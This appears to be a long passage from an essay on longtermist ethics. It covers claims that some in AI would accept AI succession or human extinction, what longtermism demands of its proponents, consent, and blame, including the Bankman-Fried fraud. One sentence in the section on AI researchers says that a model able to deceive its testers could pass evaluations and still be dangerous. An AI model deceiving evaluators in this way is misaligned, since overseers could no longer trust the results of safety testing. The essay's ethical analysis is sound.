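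Hendrycks also quotes two writers who he says work at the think tank Forethought rather than at an AI company. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, not with democracy. Adelstein's proposal is better evidence, though it comes from one philosopher, and he doesn't mention killing anyone.

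Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction for utilitarian reasons, but he argues that they could put everyone at risk without endorsing it. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in charge of everything, and some engineers think this will deprive the future of an enormous amount of happiness. Even if they hoped that nobody would die, they might release AIs that they expect to rule well, without any guarantee that humans would survive.

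This could happen, and it would be a terrible abuse of power. But Hendrycks predicts how utilitarians would choose without showing that any of them has made such a choice or plans to. The claim that they would "almost certainly" choose AIs over humans also fits poorly with what effective altruists told Rethink Priorities in 2024. On average, they were mildly sceptical that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds.

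The essay got a mixed reception among effective altruists. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the movement's online forum, praised it as well informed and urged others to have an answer ready. A commenter objected that the essay makes effective altruists sound happy to see humans replaced by contented AIs, when they worry about extinction almost obsessively. The commenter added that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control for much the same reasons Barnett acknowledged for delay, such as the chance that AIs would feel nothing.

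The second point is sound, but the protection it gives humans is conditional. If good evidence of happy AIs appears, a utilitarian who opposes replacement because AIs may not be conscious has a reason to reconsider, while someone who thinks people have a right not to be replaced does not.

The commenter also complained that Hendrycks assumes impartial utilitarianism is wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, and noted that slave owners would have disliked them too. An unwelcome conclusion does not refute a theory, but part of Hendrycks's case would hold even if utilitarianism were correct, because he also objects to a small group gambling with everyone's lives based on a view that most people reject.

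Others in the discussion doubted that the hope of happy AIs is a reason to build superintelligence quickly. If an AI's makers failed to control its goals, those goals might not include anyone's happiness. Someone replied that such an AI might still be very good at looking after its own well-being.

### Where the 10% and 5% come from

Hendrycks's essay gives figures for how many AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction. About 10% supposedly accept it because they think AI will be "morally superior to humans" and the universe will be better without us, and about 5% because they think AI will be fitter for survival and that we should go extinct as most species do.

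Both numbers are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Hendrycks repeats them without describing a sample, a questionnaire or any other method, so there is no basis for quoting them as survey results. "AI professionals" could mean a few thousand researchers at leading companies or everyone who works with the technology. It's also unclear whether the two groups overlap, so adding the numbers to get 15% could count some people twice.

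Hendrycks treats the larger figure as a measure of utilitarian reasoning, but the quoted reason isn't necessarily utilitarian. Someone who calls AI morally superior might mean that it would treat others better than we do, which they could believe without thinking that happiness should be maximised. Neither figure measures the number of longtermists, who could be in either group or neither.

An informed guess is still useful when people have reasons to hide their opinions. Hendrycks mentions an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who announced that he no longer worked there because of his posts about his views on AI. After that, others in the industry may not answer honestly even if someone runs a proper survey.

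### Successionists and longtermists

Some people say openly that AI should replace us. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has said, without attaching a condition, that "we should not resist succession" to AI. Asked about human extinction, he said it would be OK if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, which is a very large "if". Larry Page, Google's co-founder, reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step.

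Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism, whose followers want to develop AI as fast as possible. He describes it as having no particular loyalty to biological life. According to Hendrycks, accelerationists want more intelligence, complexity and energy use, while utilitarians want more well-being. An accelerationist could welcome a galaxy full of highly intelligent machines that felt nothing, which would have no value on the total view.

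Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, puts more weight on consciousness. He compares it to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and he wants us to consider whether a "worthy successor" could carry it further. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended an invitation-only symposium he organised in New York. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

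The remark helps estimate how many people hold such views. Successionists can gather a roomful of well-connected people, but Faggella himself thinks such gatherings are rare. Attendance doesn't prove agreement, since Carson attended without agreeing, and employees' views don't necessarily represent their company's.

Longtermism does not specify who should live in the far future, and Ord and MacAskill became known for trying to prevent human extinction. A successionist may have no interest in adding up well-being over millions of years. Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable is a forecast, and even if it were true, succession could still be good or bad.

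One person can hold both views. A longtermist who accepts the total view, thinks AIs would be much happier than humans and recognises no right of humans to survive has a strong reason to favour replacing humans with AIs. To identify such people, researchers would have to ask about each of these beliefs, and none of the surveys of effective altruists described above covered them all.

### How the groups merged in the press

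By the autumn of 2026, a newspaper reader could easily have thought that effective altruists, rationalists, utilitarians and longtermists were one group. Rationalists are people, many connected with the forum LessWrong, who try to improve their reasoning and often fear that AI will kill everyone. The groups overlap in membership and share many concerns, so journalists had good reason to mention them together.

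Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, from September 17, combined three of them under the abbreviation "ERL". It appeared during a public panic over AI that began with a Twitter thread by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic. The columnist, who admits having no AI expertise, calls the popular versions of ERL a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas" and is troubled that so many people who warn about AI believe them. The columnist sensibly adds that ERL's absurdity would not make AI safe.

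The column also misses the reason for the alarm when it says that rationalists focus on extinction events that are often centuries or even millions of years away. Most people in these circles who fear extinction from AI expect the danger within their own lifetimes. The value that longtermists think we would lose lies millions of years away.

A day later, Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicted that its stock market debut would bring the movement billions of dollars. The prediction was reasonable, given the founders' pledges, but the description is much less precise. Suppose that half of Anthropic's staff were effective altruists, half of those were longtermists, half of those accepted the total view, and half of those would risk human extinction for it. Only one employee in 16 would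 then hold all the views that readers might associate with the label. The true fractions are unknown, but each step excludes some people, so the label can make such views seem more common at the company than they are.

The merger also allowed critics to accuse the same people of opposite faults. Talking Points Memo distrusted them for believing that AI might wipe out humanity. In November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that their movement had become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Both complaints may be fair, because a large movement can contain people who are terrified of AI and people who would welcome its rule, but no individual should be held responsible for both views.

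## Checking whether proponents accept the costs for themselves

Critics of longtermism often suspect that its supporters want other people to make the sacrifices for the future. Surveys can't settle whether this suspicion is fair, because people can say that future generations matter without giving anything up. What supporters do with their own money, time and bodies is better evidence, but it means little until we know how much longtermism requires of them.

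### What the view demands

People who complain that utilitarianism is too demanding usually have in mind Peter Singer's argument that the well-off should give much of their money to the world's poorest. Mogensen argues in *Moral demands and the far future* that if the future is as large as longtermists expect, a utilitarian's duty to help the poor gives way to a duty to improve the long-term future. Ending poverty would not reduce what we owe to 10¹⁶ people who don't exist yet, which weakens some philosophers' defense that utilitarianism asks a lot only because the world contains so much poverty.

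Economists have studied a version of this problem since 1928, when Frank Ramsey asked how much a generation should save if it cares equally about every later one. In a simple model that Mogensen takes from the economist Partha Dasgupta, the best share of output to save is roughly

*s*\* = (*r* − *δ*) / (*ηr*),

where *r* is the return on savings, *δ* is the chance of extinction in each period, and *η* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With a return of 4%, an extinction risk of 0.1% and *η* = 1, each generation should save 97.5% of what it produces. Someone who earned $50,000 would live on $1,250.

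The model leaves out productivity growth that happens without saving, and a more realistic version by James Mirrlees gives a savings rate of up to 50%. Raising *η* to 2 also cuts the savings rate to about half, but it increases what the rich owe the poor today. A person who spends $36,000 a year might have to give up half of it to stop someone who lives on $360 a year from losing $3.60.

You might object that you should only have to do your fair share, meaning what you would have to do if everyone else did theirs. This limit greatly reduces what each rich person owes the poor, but Rhys Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper explains why it has the opposite effect on what we owe the future. "Everyone" includes later generations, and if they all do their part, humanity is more likely to survive and flourish. That makes the future worth more, so we have to do more to protect it.

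The demands don't depend on the total view either. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills young children after great suffering, affects about one in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, more than 30 billion of the next 10¹⁶ people would have it. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people still has an enormous reason to prevent lives with that much suffering.

### How much room a prerogative leaves

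The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that you may give your own interests extra weight, say *k* times the weight of a stranger's. Mogensen asks how large *k* would have to be for you to be allowed to refuse sacrifices for the far future. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people will live in the future and that your death would make extinction slightly less likely. The table shows how much weight you would have to give your own life to be allowed to refuse to die, and what else that weight would excuse. The risk in the last column is about the same as that of cycling 35 miles.

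| Cut in extinction risk from your death | Strangers' lives your own must outweigh | Strangers you could let die to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 million | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 10 billion | 10,000 |

The middle row is Mogensen's own example, and he finds the higher weights not credible. With the larger populations that Bostrom considers, you would be allowed to refuse to save billions of people even if saving them carried a much smaller risk to you than driving to the supermarket.

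Many people can give money to help the far future, though hardly anyone will ever have the chance to die for it. By Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, each dollar spent on AI safety saves one expected future life, so spending $4 on a coffee instead means saving four fewer expected lives. A longtermist who believes this figure has no obvious reason to stop giving before poverty makes it hard to work.

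Greaves and colleagues say that we must act because the personal sacrifice is "comparatively small". That is plausible for the first tenth of someone's income but much less so for the last. A longtermist could adopt a fixed limit, such as never having to give more than 10% or never having to die. This avoids the absurd weights in the table, but it also means that beyond some point the size of the future no longer affects what we must do. *In defense of stakes-sensitivity* adds that good people want to act well, not just do their duty, and can have decisive reasons to do more than duty requires.

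Wherever the limit falls, a prerogative protects only the person who would have to act. A donor can appeal to it to keep her holiday, but it doesn't help a child who sleeps without a bednet, because nobody is asking the child to do anything. The economist Tyler Cowen suggests that utilitarians may have to resist the conclusion that we should redistribute from the poor to the rich because the rich earn higher returns and growth benefits later generations. Critics therefore have good reason to ask what proponents themselves give up.

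### Money, careers and kidneys

Ord set up Giving What We Can after working out how much good his future income could do. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income, for life, to charities they consider highly effective. Its *August News* (2025) announced that 10,000 people had taken the pledge and that pledgers had given more than $50 million in 2024, or roughly $5,000 each. A year later, its *The 10% Pledge* listed 11,153 pledgers.

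Most people in rich countries give a far smaller share, so this is a real sacrifice, but it is far below the 50% or 97.5% in the economists' models. Giving What We Can points out that anyone with $65,000 a year after tax is in the richest 1% of the world. After giving away a tenth, that person has $58,500 left. The pledge also covers people who care only about malaria or farmed animals, so the totals don't show how much longtermists give.

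Ord, one of the best-known longtermists, has given much more than the pledge requires. According to LittleSis' *Toby Ord*, a profile in an online database of influential people, he first capped his income at £20,000 a year and later at £18,000, rising with inflation. By the end of 2019 he had given away £106,000, or 28% of what he had earned. Giving What We Can's *Toby Ord*, an undated profile, reports that his donations go to groups working on global development and poverty, which help the people longtermists supposedly neglect. He also writes in *The Precipice* that he signed over the book's advance and royalties to charities that protect the long-term future.

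In a 2022 profile for The New Yorker, Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported that MacAskill kept about £26,000 a year and gave away the rest.

The largest pledges come from Anthropic's founders, whose connection to longtermism is less clear. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that two of them, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have also signed the 10% Pledge, as has their colleague Amanda Askell. But the Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism.

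The founders have promised 80%, a far larger share than Ord's 28%, but giving it away would reduce their comfort much less. If the pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock market debut, the founders would keep another $28 billion, or $4 billion each. That is more than each founder's entire fortune in January 2026, which Fortune (2026) put at about $3.7 billion.

No law forces them to keep this pledge. Torres told Transformer that effective altruists have long worried about people's values drifting, and that this has happened to leading figures. Bankman-Fried, who spent some of his fortune on private jets and a Bahamas penthouse, is the obvious cautionary example. But Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of the movement, mostly expects Anthropic's staff to honour their pledges. Some people in the field already give more than they can easily spare.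 One AI safety researcher reported donating $129,000 in 2025, more than he earned that year, to American politicians and other political work on AI safety.

A harder test for shareholders in an AI company is whether they will fund groups that want to stop or slow its work. Such a gift would cost them the money they give and, if the group succeeded, some of the value of their shares. Transformer expects groups such as PauseAI to receive little of the money. Employees might simply think a pause is a bad idea, but it is hard for them or anyone else to trust that judgment when agreeing with PauseAI could cost them a fortune.

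Working on AI risk isn't necessarily a sacrifice either. Fortune (2026) reported that some job candidates spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching because an offer can raise their salary by $200,000. Someone who took such a job and gave away a tenth of the raise would still be $180,000 a year better off before tax. People who turn down such jobs to work for a charity or a grant-maker give up a lot of pay, sometimes millions of dollars a year. But outsiders rarely hear about declined offers, so this sacrifice is easy to overlook.

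Donating a kidney is harder to dismiss as a career move. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, donated one to a stranger in 2011. Nobody seems to have counted how many longtermists have done the same. Law and colleagues compared effective altruists with organ donors, but the donors were a separate group.

Longtermists who trust their own numbers also have an odd reason not to donate a kidney. The operation might give one patient several more years of life. But if recovery costs the donor four weeks' pay at $1,000 a week, giving that $4,000 to charity would have saved one person from malaria, or 4,000 expected future lives if it went to AI safety. Donating a kidney is therefore excellent evidence that someone cares about strangers, but not that they put the far future first.

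### Accepting an earlier death

Supporters of slower AI development could die waiting for a cure, and their risk depends heavily on their age. A typical American man of 25 has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he turns 45. A man of 80 has a higher chance than that of dying within a year.

In Bostrom's example, the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so a year's delay lowers everybody's risk by two percentage points. A 25-year-old has about a 0.2% chance of dying during that year, and an 80-year-old about 6%. On these numbers, the 25-year-old should want the delay for purely selfish reasons, so his support for it isn't evidence that he is willing to make sacrifices. The 80-year-old would be accepting a higher overall risk of death, so his support would be strong evidence of that willingness.

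People who argue online about pausing AI sometimes say what they would accept for themselves. One commenter put their own chance of dying in the next 20 years at 1.5% to 3%, and agreed that waiting that long for advanced AI would be a small but real personal sacrifice. One supporter of a pause admitted they would be much more opposed if they expected to die of old age within five years. Another writer would accept roughly a year's delay to cut existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, even though about 0.7% of people die every year.

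The admission about old age suggests that some support for delay depends on how little the supporter stands to lose. But these are only a few comments, and their writers aren't necessarily longtermists.

The academics who write about these questions say less about what they would give up themselves. Häggström opposes racing ahead with AI, but he fears that the race will kill him, so he isn't offering to give anything up. Bostrom would not, all things considered, endorse the standpoint of his paper on timing, but he doesn't say how many years of his own life he would trade for the considerations it leaves out. None of the philosophers who built the case for longtermism seems to have said in print that they would accept dying sooner to make the far future safer.

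### Agreeing to be the one who suffers

Nobody can prove through their actions that they would undergo torture for the far future, so the only evidence is what people say, and most of it suggests they would not. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* criticises the view that extreme suffering takes absolute priority over happiness, yet its author finds it "almost inconceivable that I'd willingly accept extreme suffering", whatever the reward. The author compares this to refusing to trade a loved one for any amount of money.

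In a thought experiment from another online debate, you can have as much happiness as you like if you first endure 70 years of the worst torture imaginable. The writer who posed it would refuse, and imagines that even someone who had accepted and already endured the torture would call it a terrible mistake. A reader replied that a perfectly rational and fully informed person ought to accept, but didn't say they would accept it themselves.

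This offer is also much better than the one that worries critics of longtermism, because the happiness goes to the person who suffers rather than to other people. No prominent longtermist appears to have said they would take the place of the child in Omelas, or of the patient whom doctors leave to die so that the money can go to reducing extinction risk.

We shouldn't read too much into this silence. Most people would refuse to be tortured to save a thousand strangers, but they might still believe the world would be better if they agreed. They could be frightened, or think that nobody has to make such a sacrifice. A philosopher who said she would gladly accept the torture wouldn't prove much either, since she knows she won't have to go through with it.

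### What hypocrisy would show

In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen asks how wealthy people who believe in equality can justify keeping their money. If they can't, that reflects on them but doesn't make inequality fair. Similarly, a longtermist living in luxury doesn't make future people matter less.

Cohen considers the excuse that one rich person's donations are too small to make a difference, since an egalitarian who gives everything away still lives in an unequal society. Longtermists can't easily use this excuse, because their case depends on the enormous expected value of very small contributions. Someone who tells donors that each dollar saves a life contradicts that argument if they then say their own dollars are too few to matter.

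Proponents' conduct is some evidence of their sincerity. If people who know the longtermist argument spend their money as though it were false, they may be weak-willed, or they may not quite believe it. A widespread failure to act on the argument would even be slight evidence against it, because the people who know it best might sense a flaw that they can't identify. By contrast, Ord and MacAskill's giving shows that they take their duties to strangers seriously, although it can't show that they are right about the far future.

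Hypocrisy might also affect whether someone may ask others to make sacrifices. Cohen discussed this problem of standing in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), an essay about who is entitled to condemn terrorists. A person who has done similar things may be in no position to criticise, even if the criticism is correct.

Judith Jarvis Thomson drew a stronger conclusion in 2008. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can do nothing, turn it onto a track where it will kill one stranger, or turn it onto yourself. Thomson thought that you don't have to die for the five, but that if you won't, you may not make the stranger die for them. Few of us would turn the trolley onto ourselves, so she concluded that few of us could decently turn it onto the stranger, even if we had no way to turn it onto ourselves.

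Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, replies that this confuses a person's character with what the person ought to do. Suppose you are so selfish that you wouldn't accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. You should still blacken somebody else's toenail if that is the only way to save the five. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft may be poorly placed to call for conscription, but whether the country should have it depends on the war.

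Shaver seems right, and his reply applies to governments and donors as well as bystanders. Whether it is a mistake to move money from bednets to AI safety doesn't depend on whether the donor lives on £18,000 a year or is a billionaire.

Shaver also suggests that someone who feels disqualified from a decision because they would not accept the sacrifice themselves could hand it to a person who would have. Few people in AI follow that advice literally, but some organisations apply a similar idea to their funding. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives.

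### Why willingness is no substitute for consent

Thomson also considered a bystander who would happily have turned the trolley onto himself. She thought he still may not turn it onto the stranger, because the stranger hasn't agreed to die and the bystander is allowed to do nothing. Shaver isn't persuaded, since five people die if the bystander does nothing, and most people think turning the trolley is permissible even though the stranger never agreed. But he points out that, on Thomson's reasoning, the bystander's own willingness to die makes no difference, because killing the stranger without consent would be just as wrong for a bystander who was unwilling to die.

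A longtermist's sincere offer to suffer for the future can make it permissible for her to suffer, because it is her life, but it can't make it permissible to hurt someone who has made no such offer. Suicide bombers give up their own lives for a cause, and few people think this gives them any more right to kill others.

A longtermist might answer that everyone would agree to put the future first if they didn't know who they would be. Suppose you had an equal chance of being any of 10¹⁴ people. Your chance of being one of the 250,000 saved by a billion dollars' worth of bednets would be one in 400 million, so you might well prefer to spend the money on preventing extinction. But the parents of a child with malaria know who they are, and they never made this agreement. The claim that they would have made it in ignorance is at best an argument that the policy is fair.

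Actual consent isn't always necessary. Governments tax and quarantine people who object, and a donor doesn't need permission from the poor to fund an AI laboratory's critics instead of a clinic, because the donor isn't taking anything that belongs to the poor. Consent matters much more when a policy would injure people or expose them to serious danger, and those who favour such a policy can't consent for everyone else, however much they are prepared to endure themselves.

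## Judging the conduct of people who hold these views

A person can be badly wrong about what we owe the future and still be sincere and generous. How much these qualities should soften our judgement depends on what she has done with the belief. If a student concludes in a seminar that it would be right to sacrifice a city for the galaxy, we can tell her that the argument is bad, but she has hurt nobody so far.

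Advocates bear more responsibility, because other people may act on what they say. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that a newspaper should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that someone who says this to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. Publishing a paper about extinction is like making the claim in a newspaper, while telling a frightened man with a gun that one scientist is about to kill everybody is more like making it to the mob. Even in a book, an advocate should say plainly what the view does not permit, as Ord and MacAskill do.

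People who act on a belief are responsible for what they do to others. People with power can also be at fault before they have harmed anyone. A minister who thinks that enough future lives could justify a massacre is more alarming than a student who thinks the same, because the minister might be able to order one. She is already doing something wrong if she makes sure that nobody could stop her.

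### Whether a sincere mistake is an excuse

The philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks sincere moral mistakes excuse far more than we usually suppose. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), he considers an ancient Hittite lord who keeps slaves in a society where nobody questions slavery. The lord treats people terribly, but it has never occurred to him that this is wrong. Rosen's argument runs roughly as follows:

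1. If someone does wrong because he doesn't know that the act is wrong, he is to blame for it only if he is to blame for not knowing.
2. He is to blame for not knowing only if his ignorance comes from an earlier failure for which he is to blame, such as refusing to listen to an objection.
3. Either he knew that this earlier failure was wrong, or he didn't, and then the first two steps apply to it as well.
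4. So any blame must start from a moment when he knowingly did wrong.

We can seldom be sure that such a moment occurred. Rosen concludes that we should seldom be confident when we blame anyone.

Elizabeth Harman disagrees in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). She thinks factual ignorance can excuse someone, such as a nurse who injects a drug that someone else mislabelled. But she thinks a person who does wrong because of a false moral belief usually cares too little about what makes the act wrong, and that this is enough for blame, however he came to hold the belief. One of her examples is Max, a Mafia member whom few of us would excuse even though he sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's finances.

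Harman's view fits what most people think about Max, but it is hard to apply to longtermists without first deciding whether they are right. If future people count as much as we do, a donor who ignores 10¹⁴ of them may be the one who cares too little, but if Curran and Heikkinen are right, a donor who passes over a dying child has given that child's claim too little weight.

Many longtermist mistakes would also be partly factual. Someone who overestimates what a billion dollars of AI safety research achieves is more like the nurse than Max, provided she took reasonable care with the estimate. Rosen and Harman can both blame someone who suspected the estimate was wrong, knew she should check it and avoided doing so.

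### Right motives and wrong acts

Parfit describes a different way to do wrong without deserving blame, which he calls blameless wrongdoing. In *Reasons and Persons*, a mother called Clare can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She helps her child because she loves him. If the right act is always the one with the best outcome, Clare acts wrongly. But the world would be worse if parents didn't love their children, so she would also be wrong to rid herself of the love that led her to help him.

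The idea that a person can act wrongly because of a disposition she is right to have helps utilitarians who want people to follow firm rules. Suppose a utilitarian official refuses to authorise a killing in the one case where it really would have saved a million people. By her own theory, refusing was a dreadful mistake, but she was right to keep the disposition that led her to refuse.

Someone who trains himself to break any rule when his calculations favour it may occasionally do what is best. He is still dangerous, because his calculations will often be wrong and his victims will have no warning. If he miscalculates and steals a fortune, he can't excuse himself as Clare does, because nobody has good reason to want him to remain willing to steal.

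### What to ask about an act

Before judging a particular person, we should find out whether she withheld help, imposed a risk or injured someone directly, and whether the people affected had agreed to it.

It also matters whether someone acting on longtermist views let others challenge her reasoning. If she published her estimates and listened to critics, she did much of what we can expect of a fallible person. Nobody could correct plans she kept hidden. She needs to be more certain before an irreversible act, because finding the mistake later won't help.

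An act can still be good when the person doing it gains from it. But the gain gives her a motive to believe whatever justifies the act, so we should trust her own judgment of it less.

| | Donor who skips bednets | AI researcher who fears extinction | Sam Bankman-Fried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of cost | Withheld help | Imposed risk | Direct harm |
| Consent of those affected | None, and she doesn't need it | None | None; he told customers their money was safe |
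| Open to challenge | Yes, if she explains her choice | Partly, since companies keep much of the evidence secret | No |
| Reversible | Not for a child who dies | Not if the worst happens | Partly |
| Personal gain | Little | Often a very large salary | Property and political influence |

### The donor

By Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, a donor who gives $4,000 to pandemic preparedness could have saved one person by spending it on bednets instead. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, her gift saves an expected 0.8 future lives, slightly fewer than the bednets would have. If 10¹⁸ are, it saves an expected 8,000. Careful people disagree about which number to use, so it would be harsh to blame her for picking the wrong one.

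She has also done no worse than a neighbour who spent $4,000 on a cruise. Some critics may still find it cold to weigh a child's death and decide against preventing it. It can be, if she considers the death negligible. But she might equally see it as a terrible loss that she couldn't prevent without leaving something worse more likely to happen. A hospital manager has to think the same way every time the budget runs out.

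We would have better grounds for blame if she chose the cause because it was fashionable and refused to look at evidence that the charity achieved nothing. We can also ask more of a large foundation. When it moves a billion dollars, it may decide whether 250,000 people live, and none of them can vote its directors out. It owes the public a full account of its reasoning and should seriously consider objections from people who know more about malaria than its staff do.

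### The researcher who fears the work

Many people who build advanced AI say it might kill everyone. Häggström explains what is wrong with building it anyway by imagining a family in a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

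Häggström also finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test, three physicists examined whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged this very unlikely but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it then, so the harmless result doesn't show that they decided well.

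The researcher can't appeal to ignorance, because she believes the danger is real. She has to argue that the act isn't wrong (a justification), rather than that it is wrong but she isn't to blame (an excuse).

People who work on a project that could kill everyone usually justify it by saying that someone less careful would take their place. Suppose an employee's company has a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the chance would be 10.001% if she left. By staying, she saves an expected 80,000 lives. But if she is so talented that her work speeds the project up, leaves less time for safety research and raises the risk by the same amount, then staying causes an expected 80,000 deaths. She can't measure either effect with any confidence, and her salary gives her a reason to believe she is lowering the risk.

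The same excuse doesn't clear an arms dealer. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, has itself advised that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases. A researcher who works to make the system safer has a much better case than one who makes it more powerful, though the two jobs are sometimes hard to tell apart.

Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and he doubts that current tests can show this. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and a model capable of deceiving them could pass and still be dangerous. A researcher who knows this and tells the public that the tests prove the system safe does something worse than take a risk, because she deprives other people of the chance to object to that risk.

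I think the executives deserve most of the blame, because they decide whether to release the system and how much to tell governments. An engineer can usually only resign or complain.

### What the trial showed about Bankman-Fried

FTX's customers deposited money with the exchange to trade cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried secretly moved billions of dollars of their money to Alameda Research, a hedge fund he also owned. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023.

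Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had dated Sam Bankman-Fried and had already pleaded guilty, was the main witness to his moral views. She testified that he was a utilitarian (Weiss 2023, *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*) and thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in that framework. She said he believed utilitarian justifications of such rules "didn't work", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’*.

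If Ellison's account is right, Bankman-Fried knew the usual utilitarian case for firm rules and rejected it. She also said that his outlook had made her more willing to lie and steal.

Bankman-Fried had been open about part of this. In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) reprints an interview in which Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about its expected value. Cowen then offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried was willing, provided the new Earth was entirely separate from ours.

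If a bet has a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying it, each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is only one in 840. A person who keeps taking such bets will almost certainly lose everything, and Bankman-Fried was betting other people's savings.

Sam Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, argued in his defence that his mistakes came from a desire to do the most good, and that he made decisions with "math in his head" rather than malice in his heart (Axios, *It haunts me every day*, 2024). The prosecutor replied that, if so, Bankman-Fried would do the same again whenever he thought the mathematics justified it. Judge Lewis Kaplan seemed to agree, and saw a real risk that Bankman-Fried would do "something very bad in the future" (Fortune, 2024).

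Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried "knew it was wrong" and "knew it was criminal", according to ArcaMax's *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison*. If so, he has no excuse even on Rosen's view. But Ellison's testimony leaves open the possibility that he knew the law forbade what he did and that everyone around him would call it wrong, and still thought it was the right thing to do.

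Rosen would then have to ask whether Bankman-Fried had been knowingly careless in reaching that opinion. Harman could blame Bankman-Fried without asking this, since a person who gambles with strangers' money while assuring them that it is safe plainly cares too little about them. His secrecy is also damning, because he hid his reasoning from the customers, who had the most cause to find fault with it.

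### Philosophy or ordinary fraud

The Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Hallucinations of Grandeur* calls Bankman-Fried an "amoral capitalist" whose humanitarianism was fake, and quotes Kaplan's remark that "the goal was power and influence". Bankman-Fried spent more than $93 million on political donations and told Ellison that he had a 5% chance of becoming president. According to Futurism, he admitted in messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper after the collapse that the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". The phrase was Piper's, and he replied that this wasn't all of it but was a lot.

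Sam Bankman-Fried's political ambition doesn't settle whether his philosophy motivated him, because a utilitarian who wanted to reshape the world would also want power. His spending on property in the Bahamas is better evidence of his motives, since it is hard to see how it would help future generations. Many people commit fraud without any philosophical motive, and very few utilitarians commit it. In 2018 a group of Alameda's early employees, many of them effective altruists, quit partly because they distrusted him.

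Both explanations are probably partly true. He may have wanted money and status, as many people do, and used his moral theory to dismiss the scruples that stop others. Ellison's remark about the theory's effect on her is the best evidence that it contributed to the crime, but she was awaiting sentence when she made it and had a reason to blame somebody else's ideas. The theory she described was utilitarianism without firm rules, which could have led to the same crime even if he had cared only about malaria.

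Torres argues that effective altruism produced Bankman-Fried. At a lunch in 2012, MacAskill persuaded him to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate more. He went to the trading firm Jane Street, later worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded, and then moved into cryptocurrency. Torres also accuses MacAskill and others of lying about how modestly Bankman-Fried lived. Bankman-Fried lived in a penthouse, so the claims were false, but this doesn't prove that MacAskill and the others knew they were.

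Advising someone to earn a lot and give it away is not advising him to steal. A more serious complaint is about how the movement's leaders used their influence afterwards. Time magazine reported in 2023 that several of them, including MacAskill, had heard warnings years earlier about Bankman-Fried's conduct at Alameda. A law firm's investigation for Effective Ventures, the centre's parent organisation, found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. The leaders may deserve blame for poor judgement in promoting a man whom former colleagues distrusted, but nobody has shown that they were accomplices.

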